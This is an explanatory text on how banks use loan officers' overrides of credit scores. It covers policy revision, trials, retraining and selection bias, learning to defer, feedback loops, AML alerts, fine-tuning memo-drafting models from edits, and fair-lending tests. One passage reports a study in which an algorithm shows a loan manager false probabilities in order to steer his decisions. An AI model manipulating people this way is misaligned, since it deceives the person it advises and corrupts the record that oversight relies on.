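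When a bank corrects faulty data, it should also review the applicants whose declines nobody overrode. If a faulty feed lowered scores for six months, officers will have overridden the declines of applicants who complained or whom they happened to know. The bank has to rescore everyone it declined in that period and invite those who now pass to apply again.

Revising a policy rule can reduce the number of exceptions without making the loans any safer. When exceptions are numerous, the FDIC says managers may reconsider how much risk to accept, bring the policy into line with the bank's lending culture or the market, set new limits, or change which exceptions they permit. If the bank with the lenient branch adopted a rule that let branches approve any business they know well, the branch's vague overrides would comply with policy, but the same borrowers would default. The FDIC tells examiners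 to assess how such revisions affect the bank's risk. Repayment and profit are the right measures of a new rule, because the override rate will almost certainly fall whether or not the loans improve.

The bank can also do nothing. The OCC thought this reasonable if the change in borrowers' behaviour was small and likely to be temporary, but a bank that misjudges the change makes more poor loans the longer it waits.

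### Who proposes, challenges and approves

The staff who own the lending policy are the natural people to propose a change. Their proposal should state what they believe caused the overrides and which test ruled out each rival explanation. It should also forecast how many more or fewer applicants the bank will approve, how many will default, and how the change will affect protected groups. The region's managers can supply evidence but shouldn't have the final say, since a looser rule might help them meet their targets.

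Someone independent then has to look for faults. The consultation draft of the EBA's *Supervisory handbook on the validation of IRB rating systems* (2022) describes this process for the models that banks use to calculate capital. Validation staff list every deficiency with its severity, judge the deficiencies' combined effect, and state how confident they are, particularly when data are scarce. They also compare a revised model with the current one and investigate further if the revised model does no better. Internal auditors check that nobody has split one large change into several small ones to avoid scrutiny. A policy change deserves much the same treatment, because it can affect who gets a loan as much as a new model can.

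Senior managers or the board give final approval, depending on how much risk the change adds. The board might need to approve a new rule for every seasonal business in the country, for example, but probably not a requirement for a second signature at one branch.

### Trying the change on some applicants

The FDIC describes systems that try a "challenger" strategy on some accounts while the existing "champion" continues on the rest. In the OCC's example, a bank that plans to offer cards to 1,000 people relaxes its standards for 50 of them, allowing two 60-day delinquencies in the past year. The other 950 are the control group. The OCC says it may take up to 18 months to reach a valid conclusion about such a change.

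Fifty people can illustrate the design but are too few to support firm conclusions. If 4 percent of such accounts normally go bad, the bank should expect 2 among the 50. Chance alone would produce 4 or more about one time in seven, so even a doubling of the bad rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

To test the seasonal rule, the bank could randomly choose half of the eligible businesses and decide their applications on twelve months of statements, leaving the rest to the existing process. Within months, it would have some evidence of whether the diagnosis is right. If it is, officers should have little reason to cite seasonal income when they override decisions made under the new rule. If they keep overriding those decisions at the old rate, they were responding to something else.

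Repayment takes longer to observe, and the bank should decide beforehand what result would end the trial. Suppose it agrees to withdraw the rule if at least 10 of the first 100 loans default within two years. If the true default rate is 4 percent, the bank would withdraw a good rule less than one time in a hundred. If the rate is 12 percent, as the model predicted, it would withdraw the rule about three times in four. A stricter limit would catch more bad rules but also end more good ones. The OCC advises committing to performance bounds in advance, which matters here because the people who proposed a rule can usually find a reason to extend its trial.

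### Logging policy changes

The new rule will distort the override figures, because approvals that officers used to code as informational overrides become policy overrides on the day it starts. An analyst who doesn't know this will see informational overrides drop sharply and may conclude that the officers have lost interest or that the model has improved.

The bank can prevent this by adding its own decisions to the chronology log. The OCC's handbook lists changes in override policy and in collection strategy among the events to record. Changes in collection strategy are easy to overlook. If the bank starts calling late payers after five days instead of twenty, defaults may fall across all loans, and the model will seem to have overstated the risk of borrowers it scored correctly. Comparing overrides with loans just above the cutoff keeps the bank from attributing that drop to the officers'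 judgment.

Some changes involve no formal decision. The FDIC gives the example of a bank that takes on more risk without changing its written policy, by sending more of its card offers to people in lower score bands while keeping the same minimum score.

Each entry should include the date, the applications affected, the person who approved the change and the effect they expected. Making one change at a time also helps. If the bank lowers its cutoff and starts collecting yearly statements in the same week, it can't determine from the log which change caused the result.

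### Public cases

Few public accounts describe how a bank went from a cluster of overrides to a new policy, and none of the cases here documents every step. Banks have little reason to publish such an account, since it would show competitors and applicants how to get around the model to obtain a loan.

The closest recent case is in Australia, where banks must check that a mortgage applicant could still make the payments if the interest rate were 3 percentage points higher. After rates rose, some borrowers could no longer pass this test when they tried to move their loan to another bank, and Kadib (2023), in *Banks urged to ‘justify’ exceptions to lending guardrails*, reported fears that they were stuck in a "mortgage prison". For example, a borrower who owes $500,000 over 30 years at 6.5 percent pays about $3,160 a month. Moving to a 6 percent loan would cut her payment to about $3,000, but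 the new bank has to test whether she could pay the 9 percent rate, about $4,020 a month. She can fail that test even though the new loan would lower her risk of default.

Some banks responded by changing how they handled exceptions for such borrowers. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises them, accepted in its *Letter to ADIs* (2023) that banks could consider other evidence, such as a borrower's repayment history, but wanted exceptions to the test to stay limited. Exceptions had historically made up 2 to 3 percent of housing lending. APRA said prudent boards would assess how a change to the exceptions process affected the bank's risk, and asked banks to notify their supervisor before any material change.

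This resembles an outdated rule in the table of causes, but the buffer also protects against further rate rises and lost income, so a borrower's good record at today's rate doesn't make it pointless. The letter doesn't name the banks or say whether a review of past exceptions led to the changes, and it gives no repayment results for the new loans.

The Spanish bank's 2008 ban on approvals against a negative recommendation is another public example, but it came during a wider tightening of lending, so it is unclear how much the overrides' poor record contributed to the ban.

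## Retraining a credit model with override data

In the seasonal example, the bank changed its lending policy and put off changing the model. Retraining means fitting the model again on newer loans, and sometimes on different variables, so that it produces different scores. Developers can use override data in this process in four ways. They can use the officers' decisions as labels, which are the outcomes a model learns to predict. They can also treat the officers' reasons as hints about missing variables, add the loans made through low-side overrides to the repayment data, and use the log to work out which applications a person should review. All four uses start from the same records, and a bank that confuses them can make an accurate model worse.

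### Copying the officers' decisions

The quickest procedure takes each application as the officer saw it and labels it 1 if the officer approved it and 0 if not. Developers fit a model to predict that label, and the bank approves applicants with high predictions. Nobody has to wait two years for repayment, and even declined applicants have a label. But the resulting model estimates

P(officer approves | recorded facts)

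while the bank needs

P(borrower defaults | recorded facts)

Officers' decisions are a useful guide to repayment only if the officers are good at predicting it. The underwriter at the lenient branch showed no such skill. A model trained on her decisions would learn to approve businesses like her customers at every branch. It would also copy any discrimination in those decisions. Training an algorithm to imitate the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would probably have made it less accurate, since most of the judges' overrides did not improve on its recommendations.

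One possible remedy is to train the model only on overrides by people with good judgement. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for training medical AI on clinicians' overrides, separates the overrides by the clinician's skill. Frequent overrides by skilled clinicians suggest that the recommendations are poor, while frequent overrides by less skilled clinicians suggest that those clinicians need support. A bank could rank its officers by how well the loans they approved through overrides were repaid. But once it had enough loans per officer to distinguish skill from luck, it would also have repayment data to train on directly.

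The rules for overriding also affect how useful override decisions are as training labels. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, ran a field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine company, where an algorithm decides how to restock the machines. Workers who could override it freely reduced the stock by 1.95 percent but also cut sales by 1.19 percent. Workers limited to two downward changes per machine reduced the stock by 1.28 percent without harming sales, because they chose better products to override. This supports the earlier conjecture that a limit makes people more selective, although restocking a machine is very different from judging a borrower.

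A model can learn to imitate policy overrides accurately, but training it to do so is pointless. If a rule requires officers to decline everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the bank can program that rule directly.

### Using reasons to find a missing variable

When developers look for a missing variable, the override supplies only the idea, and the training data comes from all the bank's loans. A developer starts with a reason code that keeps recurring, such as savings held at the bank, and uses the supporting evidence to define it precisely, perhaps as the average balance over the past twelve months. The developer then looks up that balance, as it stood on the application date, for every past borrower, including those whose savings no officer mentioned. The next step is to fit a model that contains the new variable:

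log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × score + c × savings

Here p is the probability of default, and c measures what savings add to the score. If c is close to zero, either the score already reflects savings or the officers were wrong about them. If c is clearly negative and including savings improves predictions for borrowers not used to fit the model, the variable is worth adding.

Adding a fact to the model fails when the bank has it only for applicants whose officers looked for it. Suppose a field for signed contracts contains "yes" for 75 businesses and is blank for the rest. A blank may mean that nobody asked, so the model would be learning partly from whether an officer took an interest. Before using the field, the bank has to start asking every applicant and wait for the new loans to mature.

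Loan officers' written assessments may contain facts that the bank's data fields don't record. In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) added these assessments to conventional data and found that this improved predictions of default, particularly after ChatGPT had rewritten the assessments. A bank that tries this should check whether officers wrote the text before or after deciding on the loan. An officer who has already decided to approve a loan will tend to write a favourable assessment, so a model that uses it may again be copying the officer's decision.

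### Why 50 good overrides can ruin a model

Loans approved through low-side overrides often provide a bank's only repayment data on applicants below its cutoff, which makes them a natural source of training data. The developer links each override to its account, labels the loan by whether it defaulted within two years, and refits the model with these loans included.

In a hypothetical score band just below the cutoff, 20 percent of the 500 applicants would default if they all got loans. The old model correctly predicts this rate. Officers approve the best 50.

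| Group | Applicants | Defaults if approved | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by officers | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Declined | 450 | 97 | 21.6% |
| Whole band | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The bank sees only the first row. A model retrained on those loans predicts a default rate of 6 percent for the band. That is below the bank's break-even rate of 8 percent from the earlier examples, so the next time 500 such people apply, the bank approves all of them. It expects 30 defaults and a profit of $250,000, but 100 of the borrowers default and the bank loses $1.5 million.

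The officers did their job well. If they had picked 50 applicants at random, they would have had 3 or fewer defaults only about one time in 180. The mistake was to assume that the other 450 applicants were as safe as the 50 the officers chose.

How close a real model's estimate gets to 6 percent depends on the type of model. A logistic regression fits one smooth curve through all the score bands, so 50 loans might lower its estimate only part of the way to 6 percent. A machine-learning model flexible enough to fit the band separately would get closer.

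### Excluding, weighting or explaining the overrides

The developer can leave the 50 loans out of the training data. The model then has no data in the band and has to extend the pattern from above the cutoff. Suppose 7 percent of borrowers default in the band just above the cutoff, and 2.2 percent in the next band up. The odds of default more than triple from the higher band to the lower one, and another increase by the same factor gives 20 percent, which happens to be the true rate. Leaving the loans out has removed the false 6 percent. But if the true rate in the band had been 12 percent, the model would still have predicted 20, and the developer could not have detected the error from the training data.

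Exclusion also does not correct for high-side overrides. If officers declined the riskiest applicants above the cutoff, the remaining borrowers there are safer than their scores suggest. Their default rates therefore understate the risk of all applicants with those scores, even before the developer extrapolates to scores below the cutoff.

Another common repair gives each loan a weight, so that it also stands in for similar applicants who were declined:

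weight = 1 ÷ P(approved | recorded facts)

If the bank records only the score, it assigns each of the 50 borrowers a 10 percent chance of approval and a weight of 10. The weighted data contain 500 loans and 30 defaults, so the default rate is still 6 percent. Weighting restores the band to its proper share of all applicants, which helps if the officers chose using facts in the data, but it can't correct for choices based on facts outside the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of court judgments that lead a lender to reject applicants by hand but are missing from the model's data.

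Suppose the bank does record savings, and the officers approved exactly the 50 applicants who had them. The other 450 had no chance of approval, so their weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. The bank needs at least a few loans to people without savings. If it had approved 10 of the 450 at random and 2 had defaulted, each of the 10 would get a weight of 45. The 2 defaults would then count as 90, and the estimate for the whole band would be (3 + 90) ÷ 500, or 18.6 percent.

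That is close to the truth, but one default fewer would have given 9.6 percent and one more 27.6 percent. A standard measure of this fragility, which Bücker uses, is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size of these 60 loans is about 12, so the weighted estimate is roughly as reliable as one from 12 equally weighted loans. The measure can be unreliable when a few cases have enormous weights. In one of Bücker's simulations, 2 million cases should have had an effective sample size of about 96,000, but three runs gave 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000.

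The most direct way to fix the lending decision is to add savings to the model. The model then applies the 6 percent default rate only to people with savings. It estimates the rate for the others in the band from borrowers above the cutoff, both with and without savings. If those with savings default at 2 percent and those without at 7.5 percent, the odds of default with savings are about a quarter of the odds without. Applying the same ratio below the cutoff gives a default rate of about 20 percent for people without savings, near the true 21.6. The bank can then automatically approve the 50 people with savings and decline the 450 without.

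This assumes that savings matter as much below the cutoff as above it, and that savings were the officers' only reason. If 100 applicants in the band had savings and the officers picked the best 50 on some other basis, the model would learn 6 percent for all 100, and the same problem would recur in a smaller group.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that removing a little of the bias can improve a model considerably, but trying to remove all of it adds noise and makes predictions less accurate. This suggests that a bank with few override loans would do better to add a well-understood variable than to rely on extreme weights.

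### Predicting overrides with a second model

A bank can also train a separate model to predict whether an officer will override the score. The inputs are the score, the application data, the product, the branch and the officer. The training data must include applications on which the officer could have overridden the score but didn't. The predictions help managers plan reviewers' work. They also help auditors choose files to read, because an override to which the model gave a very low probability may reflect rare knowledge or a mistake.

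*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021) used such predictions to change an algorithm's packing instructions. Workers at the online retailer Alibaba departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, sometimes because they knew a better way to pack and sometimes because the instructions were too complex. The researchers designed a new algorithm that allowed for these departures and randomly assigned orders to the new or the old one. Among the targeted packages, switches to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

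The warehouse method is meant to speed up packing, whereas a lender needs to set suitable credit limits. A lender that copied the method might recommend a card limit of $2,000 because it expects the underwriter to cut the usual $5,000. Overrides would then fall even if the lower limit was wrong. The override model may also be predicting how confident underwriters are in their own judgment, rather than how risky the borrower is. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites research showing that whether people accept an algorithm's advice depends largely on their confidence in their own decisions.

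A bank could also misuse the predictions to steer its staff. In an example from *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023), a loan manager underestimates high chances of repayment, so when the system shows 80 percent he decides as if it were 67. An algorithm that has learned this habit shows him 94 percent, and he decides as if it were 80. The example assumes that the manager has no information of his own, yet such information is the main reason to allow overrides. Steering would also spoil the override log, which would then record reactions to false numbers. Xu and Dean show that once a manager knows about the manipulation and responds strategically, the algorithm can convey only a rough range.

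### Learning to defer to a person

Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases to leave to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 showed how to train the predictions and the deferral rule together. The system needs past cases with the model's prediction, a person's decision and the eventual outcome. It estimates what each one's mistakes cost on a given type of case, and defers if

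cost of the model's mistakes − cost of the person's mistakes > cost of the review

Suppose a campsite and a restaurant both score 200, in the middle of the referral band, where the model's mistakes cost an average of $400 per case. If an underwriter reviewed them, her mistakes would cost an average of $150 for the campsite, whose yearly accounts she reads, and $380 for the restaurant. If a review costs $105, the campsite should go to her because she would save $250 in mistakes, but the restaurant shouldn't because she would save only $20. An ordinary referral band would send her both, because it depends only on the score.

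When underwriters have limited time, the system has to choose among the cases that pass this test. If 70 qualify today and the staff can review 40, the 40 with the largest savings should go first. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) does this for fraud checks on applications, giving each expert a workload limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a queue, so the cost of deferring a case rises with the number already waiting.

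A system can also pay for more information instead of deferring. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a bank checking a transaction for fraud. The bank can buy a record of the account's recent transactions or a report on device activity, but should do so only if the gain in accuracy is worth the fee. For the campsite, twelve months of bank statements might improve the decision as much as an underwriter's review would, and cost less.

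The estimate of underwriters' mistakes is the weak point. If underwriters have only reviewed applicants with scores from 190 to 210, the bank doesn't know how well they would judge an applicant at 230. The bank also sees repayment only for the applications they approved. It can collect some of the missing evidence by sending underwriters a random sample of other applications. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies a cautious rule to fraud work: analysts keep handling a type of case until randomised audits with known results support automating it.

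### When a model shapes its own training data

A bank uses a credit model to decide who gets a loan, and those loans become the data for the next model. In the 500-applicant example, this feedback loop eventually corrects the error. The bank approves the whole band, a fifth of the borrowers default, and the next model is fitted to the true default rate. The correction takes about two years and costs about $1.5 million.

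The opposite error, wrongly rejecting a safe group, doesn't correct itself, because the bank makes no loans to that group and never sees them repay. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove how bad this can get, using a population in which everyone would repay. Nine-tenths of the applicants are of one type and a tenth of another. The model starts with a slight preference for the smaller group and accepts only them. They all repay, so retraining strengthens the preference as far as the model's settings allow. If the bank had seen everyone's outcomes, the best available setting would have treated the two groups alike.

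Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to retrain. The bank uses real outcomes for the applicants it accepted, and for each declined applicant it sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment. It then chooses the model that performs best if the declined applicants' true chances lie wherever they hurt it most. For a standard linear model, they prove that one round of this brings the bank within a fixed distance of the model it would have trained with complete data:

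distance ≤ constant × average of (upper limit − lower limit), counting accepted applicants as zero

If the bank declines 30 percent of applicants and knows each one's chance of repayment to within 20 percentage points, the average uncertainty across all applicants is 0.06. If it knows nothing about the declined applicants, the average is 0.30 and the guarantee is five times as loose. In simulated lending, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known.

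*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several feedback loops, including missing outcomes. A high predicted risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and a default then seems to confirm the prediction. Approved borrowers can improve their credit scores by repaying, a chance that declined applicants don't get. People who expect rejection may also stop applying.

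Officers also contribute to the feedback loop, because they see the score before they decide. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss when a risky choice goes wrong after the algorithm advised the safe one. This person follows the algorithm more often than the information in its advice justifies. A bank that trains on such decisions may be teaching the new model to repeat the old one's advice. To get independent judgements, the bank can ask officers to record a decision on a sample of files before they see the score.

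Loops like these can be hard to notice because the usual measures improve. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) repeatedly retrained models on three lending datasets. Accuracy rose, but recall, the share of defaulters that the model catches, fell sharply. This is possible because defaulters are rare among approved borrowers. If 4 percent of approved borrowers default, a model that predicts nobody will default is 96 percent accurate but catches no defaulters.

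Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2 to 5 percent of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the loop had become, at almost no cost in their experiments. The loss was also small in *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, where randomising 8 percent of the collector's choices lowered its expected score by about half a percent. The simulation did not measure the effect on total cash collected.

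*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) compares three ways to choose the test applicants: drawing them purely at random from an uncertain region, favouring those the current model thinks more likely to repay, and restricting the region to applicants whose confidence intervals include the approval threshold. Favouring likely payers should reduce losses, but the bank then makes fewer loans to the people it knows least about. With any method, the bank should record each applicant's chance of selection so that it can weight the loans correctly later.

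### Testing the new model before release

Lending conditions change, so developers should train the model on older loans and test it on newer ones, for example by training on loans from 2022 and 2023 and testing on those from 2024. If they split the loans at random instead, the model can learn a recession's effects from some loans and then appear to predict those effects in others. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier warning about this leakage from research on consumer loans.

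A test on later loans would still not reveal the error in the 500-applicant example. The next year, officers would again approve the best 50 applicants in the band and about 3 would default, so the new model's prediction of 6 percent would appear accurate. Kozodoi and colleagues found such tests misleading, using data from a small-loans lender that had also approved a random sample of applicants.

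For banks without such a sample, they suggest assigning each declined applicant an assumed probability of default and drawing an outcome at random from it. The bank then measures the model's performance on accepted and declined applicants together, repeats this with many draws, and averages the results. The result depends on the assumed probabilities, but it covers everyone the model will score. In their data, using this method to set the approval rate raised profit by about 8 percent, and they considered it more promising than inferring declined applicants' outcomes to train the model.

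The bank can then score live applications with the new model while still using the old one to make decisions. Stitch (2026), a software vendor, calls this shadow mode. It lets the bank catch faulty data feeds and see which applicants would get a different decision. In the example, the new model would approve 450 people whom neither the old model nor the officers would have accepted. A manager who sees that number should check which loans support it, which in this case are 50 loans to other people.

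Shadow mode can't show whether the 450 would repay, so the bank has to lend to some of them to find out. Suppose it approves 45 at random and agrees to reject the new model if 6 or more default. If the model's predicted default rate of 6 percent were right, the bank would reject it about one time in 20. At the true rate of 21.6 percent, the bank would reject it 94 percent of the time. The trial would lose about $150,000, a tenth of the loss from approving all 450. Some banks limit their exposure further by using a new model only to reconsider applicants whom the old one declined. FinRegLab (2026), a nonprofit research centre, discusses this approach.

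Results by segment matter because errors can cancel out in the total. A model may correctly predict 300 defaults among 10,000 loans while predicting 40 too many for inland businesses and 40 too few for coastal ones. For the seasonal fix, the bank should separate spring applications from autumn ones, since the old model's errors ran in opposite directions in the two seasons. It should also report override loans separately from ordinary loans in the same score band.

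The test should cover the whole lending process as well as the score. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which resulted from discussions with banks, warns that examining a model in isolation doesn't show how much other processes and criteria override it. A more accurate model could lead to worse loans if officers distrusted it and overrode it more often.

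Finally, the bank needs a way to return to the old model. Stitch recommends releasing models through a configuration change, so that a release doesn't have to wait for an update to the bank's main system. Staff could also reverse a release quickly this way. They would have to restore the old cutoff and data feeds too, because a score of 200 may represent a different level of risk in each version. The bank should decide in advance when to go back, for example when early arrears exceed a set level in any large segment. Bad loans already made under the new model will remain, but developers can use the model version in the log to identify them when they next retrain.

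### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also use models to flag accounts that may be handling criminal money. An analyst reviews each alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the analyst decides whether the activity has an innocent explanation, needs further monitoring or should go to a full investigation. Closing an alert as innocent resembles overriding a credit score, but there is no later event, like a default, to check the decision against. According to *AMLgentex* (2025), the transactions a bank reports to the authorities aren't always laundering, and even when a case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely hears about it promptly, if at all.

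For money-laundering alerts, the analyst's verdict is often the only label. A model trained on these verdicts learns to imitate the analysts, with no repayment record to expose mistakes. If analysts routinely close alerts about restaurants that deposit a lot of cash, the retrained model will stop raising them. The share of alerts that analysts uphold will rise even if some of those restaurants are laundering money.

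*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. During one month of live use with three analysts, the share of useful alerts rose from 61 percent under the old rules to over 89 percent. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of useful alerts rose from about 129 to about 269. But the analysts also read explanations of the alerts written by a language model, which may have swayed their judgments as well as informed them. A fairer comparison would have other analysts judge a mixture of alerts from the old rules and the new system, without the explanations.

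The labels also depend on which alerts people have time to read. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which simple rules would produce about 533,000 alerts a day and a machine-learning model about 255. Reviewing 255 alerts at 20 minutes each would take around 14 analysts. If there were 533,000 alerts, analysts could read only an arbitrary few, and their verdicts would be a biased sample.

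Even the better model misses much of the laundering, though according to the paper, audits, outside tips and information from other institutions should uncover some of the rest. A bank should include those cases in retraining, since its own alerts don't cover what the model misses. It can also have a second analyst review a random sample of closed alerts and of accounts that raised none. If the two analysts often disagree, the verdicts are poor labels, but even when they agree, both may be missing the same things.

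### Edits to credit memos

*Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how commercial lenders can use language models to draft credit memos, which set out the case for or against a loan. The model writes a draft y from the borrower's documents x, an officer corrects it to produce an edited version y′, and the bank can save both versions. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a pair can serve as three kinds of training data.

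The developer can treat the edited memo as the correct answer and train the model to make it more likely, by maximising the average of

log P(y′ | x)

This assumes that the officer corrected every error. An officer in a hurry may fix two errors and leave a third, which the model will then learn.

A weaker assumption is that the edited version is better than the draft. The developer then trains the model to raise the probability of y′ relative to y, compared with the original model P₀, by maximising the average of

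log σ( β × [ log (P(y′ | x) ÷ P₀(y′ | x)) − log (P(y | x) ÷ P₀(y | x)) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts.

The developer can also measure how much the officer changed each draft and train the model to write drafts that need fewer changes. Misra and colleagues count the small pieces of text that the user adds, removes or replaces. In a credit memo, this count can be a poor measure of an edit's importance. Correcting a profit margin from 12 to 2 percent adds very little to the count, though it might change the decision, while rearranging a paragraph to suit the officer's taste adds a lot.

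Each method works better for some users and data than for others, so Misra and colleagues train several models and let the system shift toward whichever one users edit least. In tests with simulated users, this did better than using a single method. All the methods treat an unedited draft as a success, which is risky for financial documents. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checked 77,272 claims in AI-written memos against company disclosures. One memo stated in three sections that Home Depot had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, when it had reported a 0.8 percent increase. A reader can't spot such an error without opening the source, so an unedited draft may only mean that nobody checked. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 40 percent of memos with 50 claims will contain at least one error.

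Edits can also contain facts that were missing from the model's inputs. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical notes that a language model had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over 45 percent contained at least one edit that the inputs didn't support, such as something a clinician had observed but not recorded. Such an edit may well be true, but a model trained on it learns to add plausible details without evidence. In a bank, an officer might add that the owner expects to renew a large contract, and a model trained on enough of these edits may start to include made-up renewals.

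Jeong and colleagues tested this by training three models to summarise hospital stays, using edits that another language model had simulated from real clinicians' summaries. After training on all the edits, the models' summaries covered more of what clinicians had written but were less faithful to the patients' records. For one model, the average accuracy rating fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. The researchers then split each set of changes into single edits, had a language model check each against the records, and reversed the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the gain in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on all the edits. When the model was trained on the filtered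 edits instead, its summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases.

The filter makes mistakes too. In a sample of 150 edits, it agreed with clinicians 78 percent of the time about whether the records supported the edit. It agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits when separating personal preferences from general improvements, so a bank should be wary of discarding edits as matters of taste.

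The unsupported edits are still useful, for the same reason informational overrides are. If officers keep adding what they learned on site visits, the bank can add their visit notes to the documents the model receives. The next draft can then include a contract renewal mentioned in the notes, and a reviewer can check it.

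## Override data and lending discrimination

A scoring model applies the same weights and cutoff to everyone. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC reasoned that if a bank decided on scores alone, two applicants with different scores would not be "similarly situated", so giving them different answers would not be unequal treatment. Overrides weaken that defence because a person chooses which low scorers deserve an exception and which high scorers deserve a closer look. If officers make fewer exceptions for a protected group or scrutinise its high scorers more often, the bank treats its members worse even though it applies the same model to everyone.

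The OCC's *Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2000) explain why discrimination happens most easily with borderline applicants. Close cases leave more room for discretion, and the result may depend on how much the lender helps the applicant. In the OCC's example, a lender finds a court judgment against a nonminority couple who want a car loan, talks to them, learns that the court had cancelled the judgment, and approves the loan. The same lender finds negative information about a minority couple and declines them without asking about it.

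Many low-side overrides begin when an officer helps a customer, for example by asking about their savings. An officer who asks only some customers treats the others worse before anyone makes an override, and the log does not record the questions the officer didn't ask.

### The examiner's comparison

Suppose a bank has a cutoff of 200 and an examiner wants to compare a protected group, B, with other applicants, A.

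| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 180 to 199 | 400 | 200 |
| Approved by low-side override | 60 (15%) | 14 (7%) |
| Applicants scoring 200 to 219 | 500 | 250 |
| Declined by high-side override | 20 (4%) | 25 (10%) |

Chance alone would produce either gap less than one time in 100. But the examiner can't rely on the rates alone, because the legal test is whether the bank treated similar people differently.

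For the low-side overrides, the examiner starts with the 60 approvals in group A. One woman scored 188 and got her loan because she had $15,000 in savings. The examiner searches the 186 declined applicants in group B for anyone who scored about 188 and had at least as much saved. If the examiner finds such an applicant, the bank has to explain the decline. It can point to a legitimate difference, such as a recent missed payment, but only if its staff considered that difference when they made the decision. A reason recorded that day is therefore much better evidence than an explanation written later for the examiner.

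For the high-side overrides, the examiner starts with the 25 declines in group B. Suppose an officer declined a man with a score of 207, citing less than a year in his job. The examiner looks for approved applicants in group A with similar scores, equally short employment and no better qualifications. If there are several, either short employment wasn't the real reason or officers enforced the standard only against some people.

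The OCC calls such a mismatch "apparent" disparate treatment because it may have an innocent explanation. If the bank's explanation isn't credible, the agency may find intentional discrimination without proof of prejudice.

ABA Risk and Compliance advises banks to test overrides that approve applicants separately from overrides that decline them. A combined rate can hide differences between groups. In one example, officers overrode the score for 80 of 900 applicants in group A and 39 of 450 in group B, or about 9 percent of each, but group A's overrides were mostly approvals and group B's were mostly declines.

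### Two explanations for the same gap

The next table gives two versions of the low-side decisions, with applicants divided by whether they had savings. Group A is the same in both.

| | Group A | Group B, version 1 | Group B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, with savings | 54 of 120 (45%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Approved, without savings | 6 of 280 (2%) | 2 of 170 (1%) | 2 of 140 (1%) |
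| All approved | 60 of 400 (15%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

In version 1, savings explain most of the gap. If officers had approved group B at group A's rates, they would have approved about 17 people instead of 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. In version 2, they would have approved about 30, which is about 16 more than they did.

Neither version establishes whether officers discriminated. In version 1, the analyst needs every applicant's savings balance, not just the balances officers recorded. Otherwise, a group that got more help documenting its savings would appear to have saved more. In version 2, group B's savings may have been smaller or more recent, which the examiner can check in the files.

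Equal override rates across groups would not show that the bank is free of discrimination either. One branch may favour group A and another group B, so that the differences cancel out in the bank's averages. And if an officer declines an applicant because of her race, she has a complaint regardless of the averages.

Repayment data can also suggest discrimination. If officers demand more of group B before making an exception, group B's override loans should default less often than group A's at the same scores. But group B's average default rate could also be lower because a few very safe people applied, so repayment data can support the file comparison but can't replace it.

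### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act in late 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. It covers both business and consumer loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, which are in Regulation B.

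For decades, Regulation B recognised two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as the officers may have done in version 2. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others without enough justification. Version 1 could have led to a disparate impact claim, since 30 percent of group A had savings and only 15 percent of group B did. The bank could have defended itself by showing that savings predict repayment and that no equally good measure would do less harm.

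The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed disparate impact from the regulation and added a statement that ECOA doesn't recognise it. The CFPB bases its case on the law's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, such as an employment law against practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, but ECOA has no such phrase.

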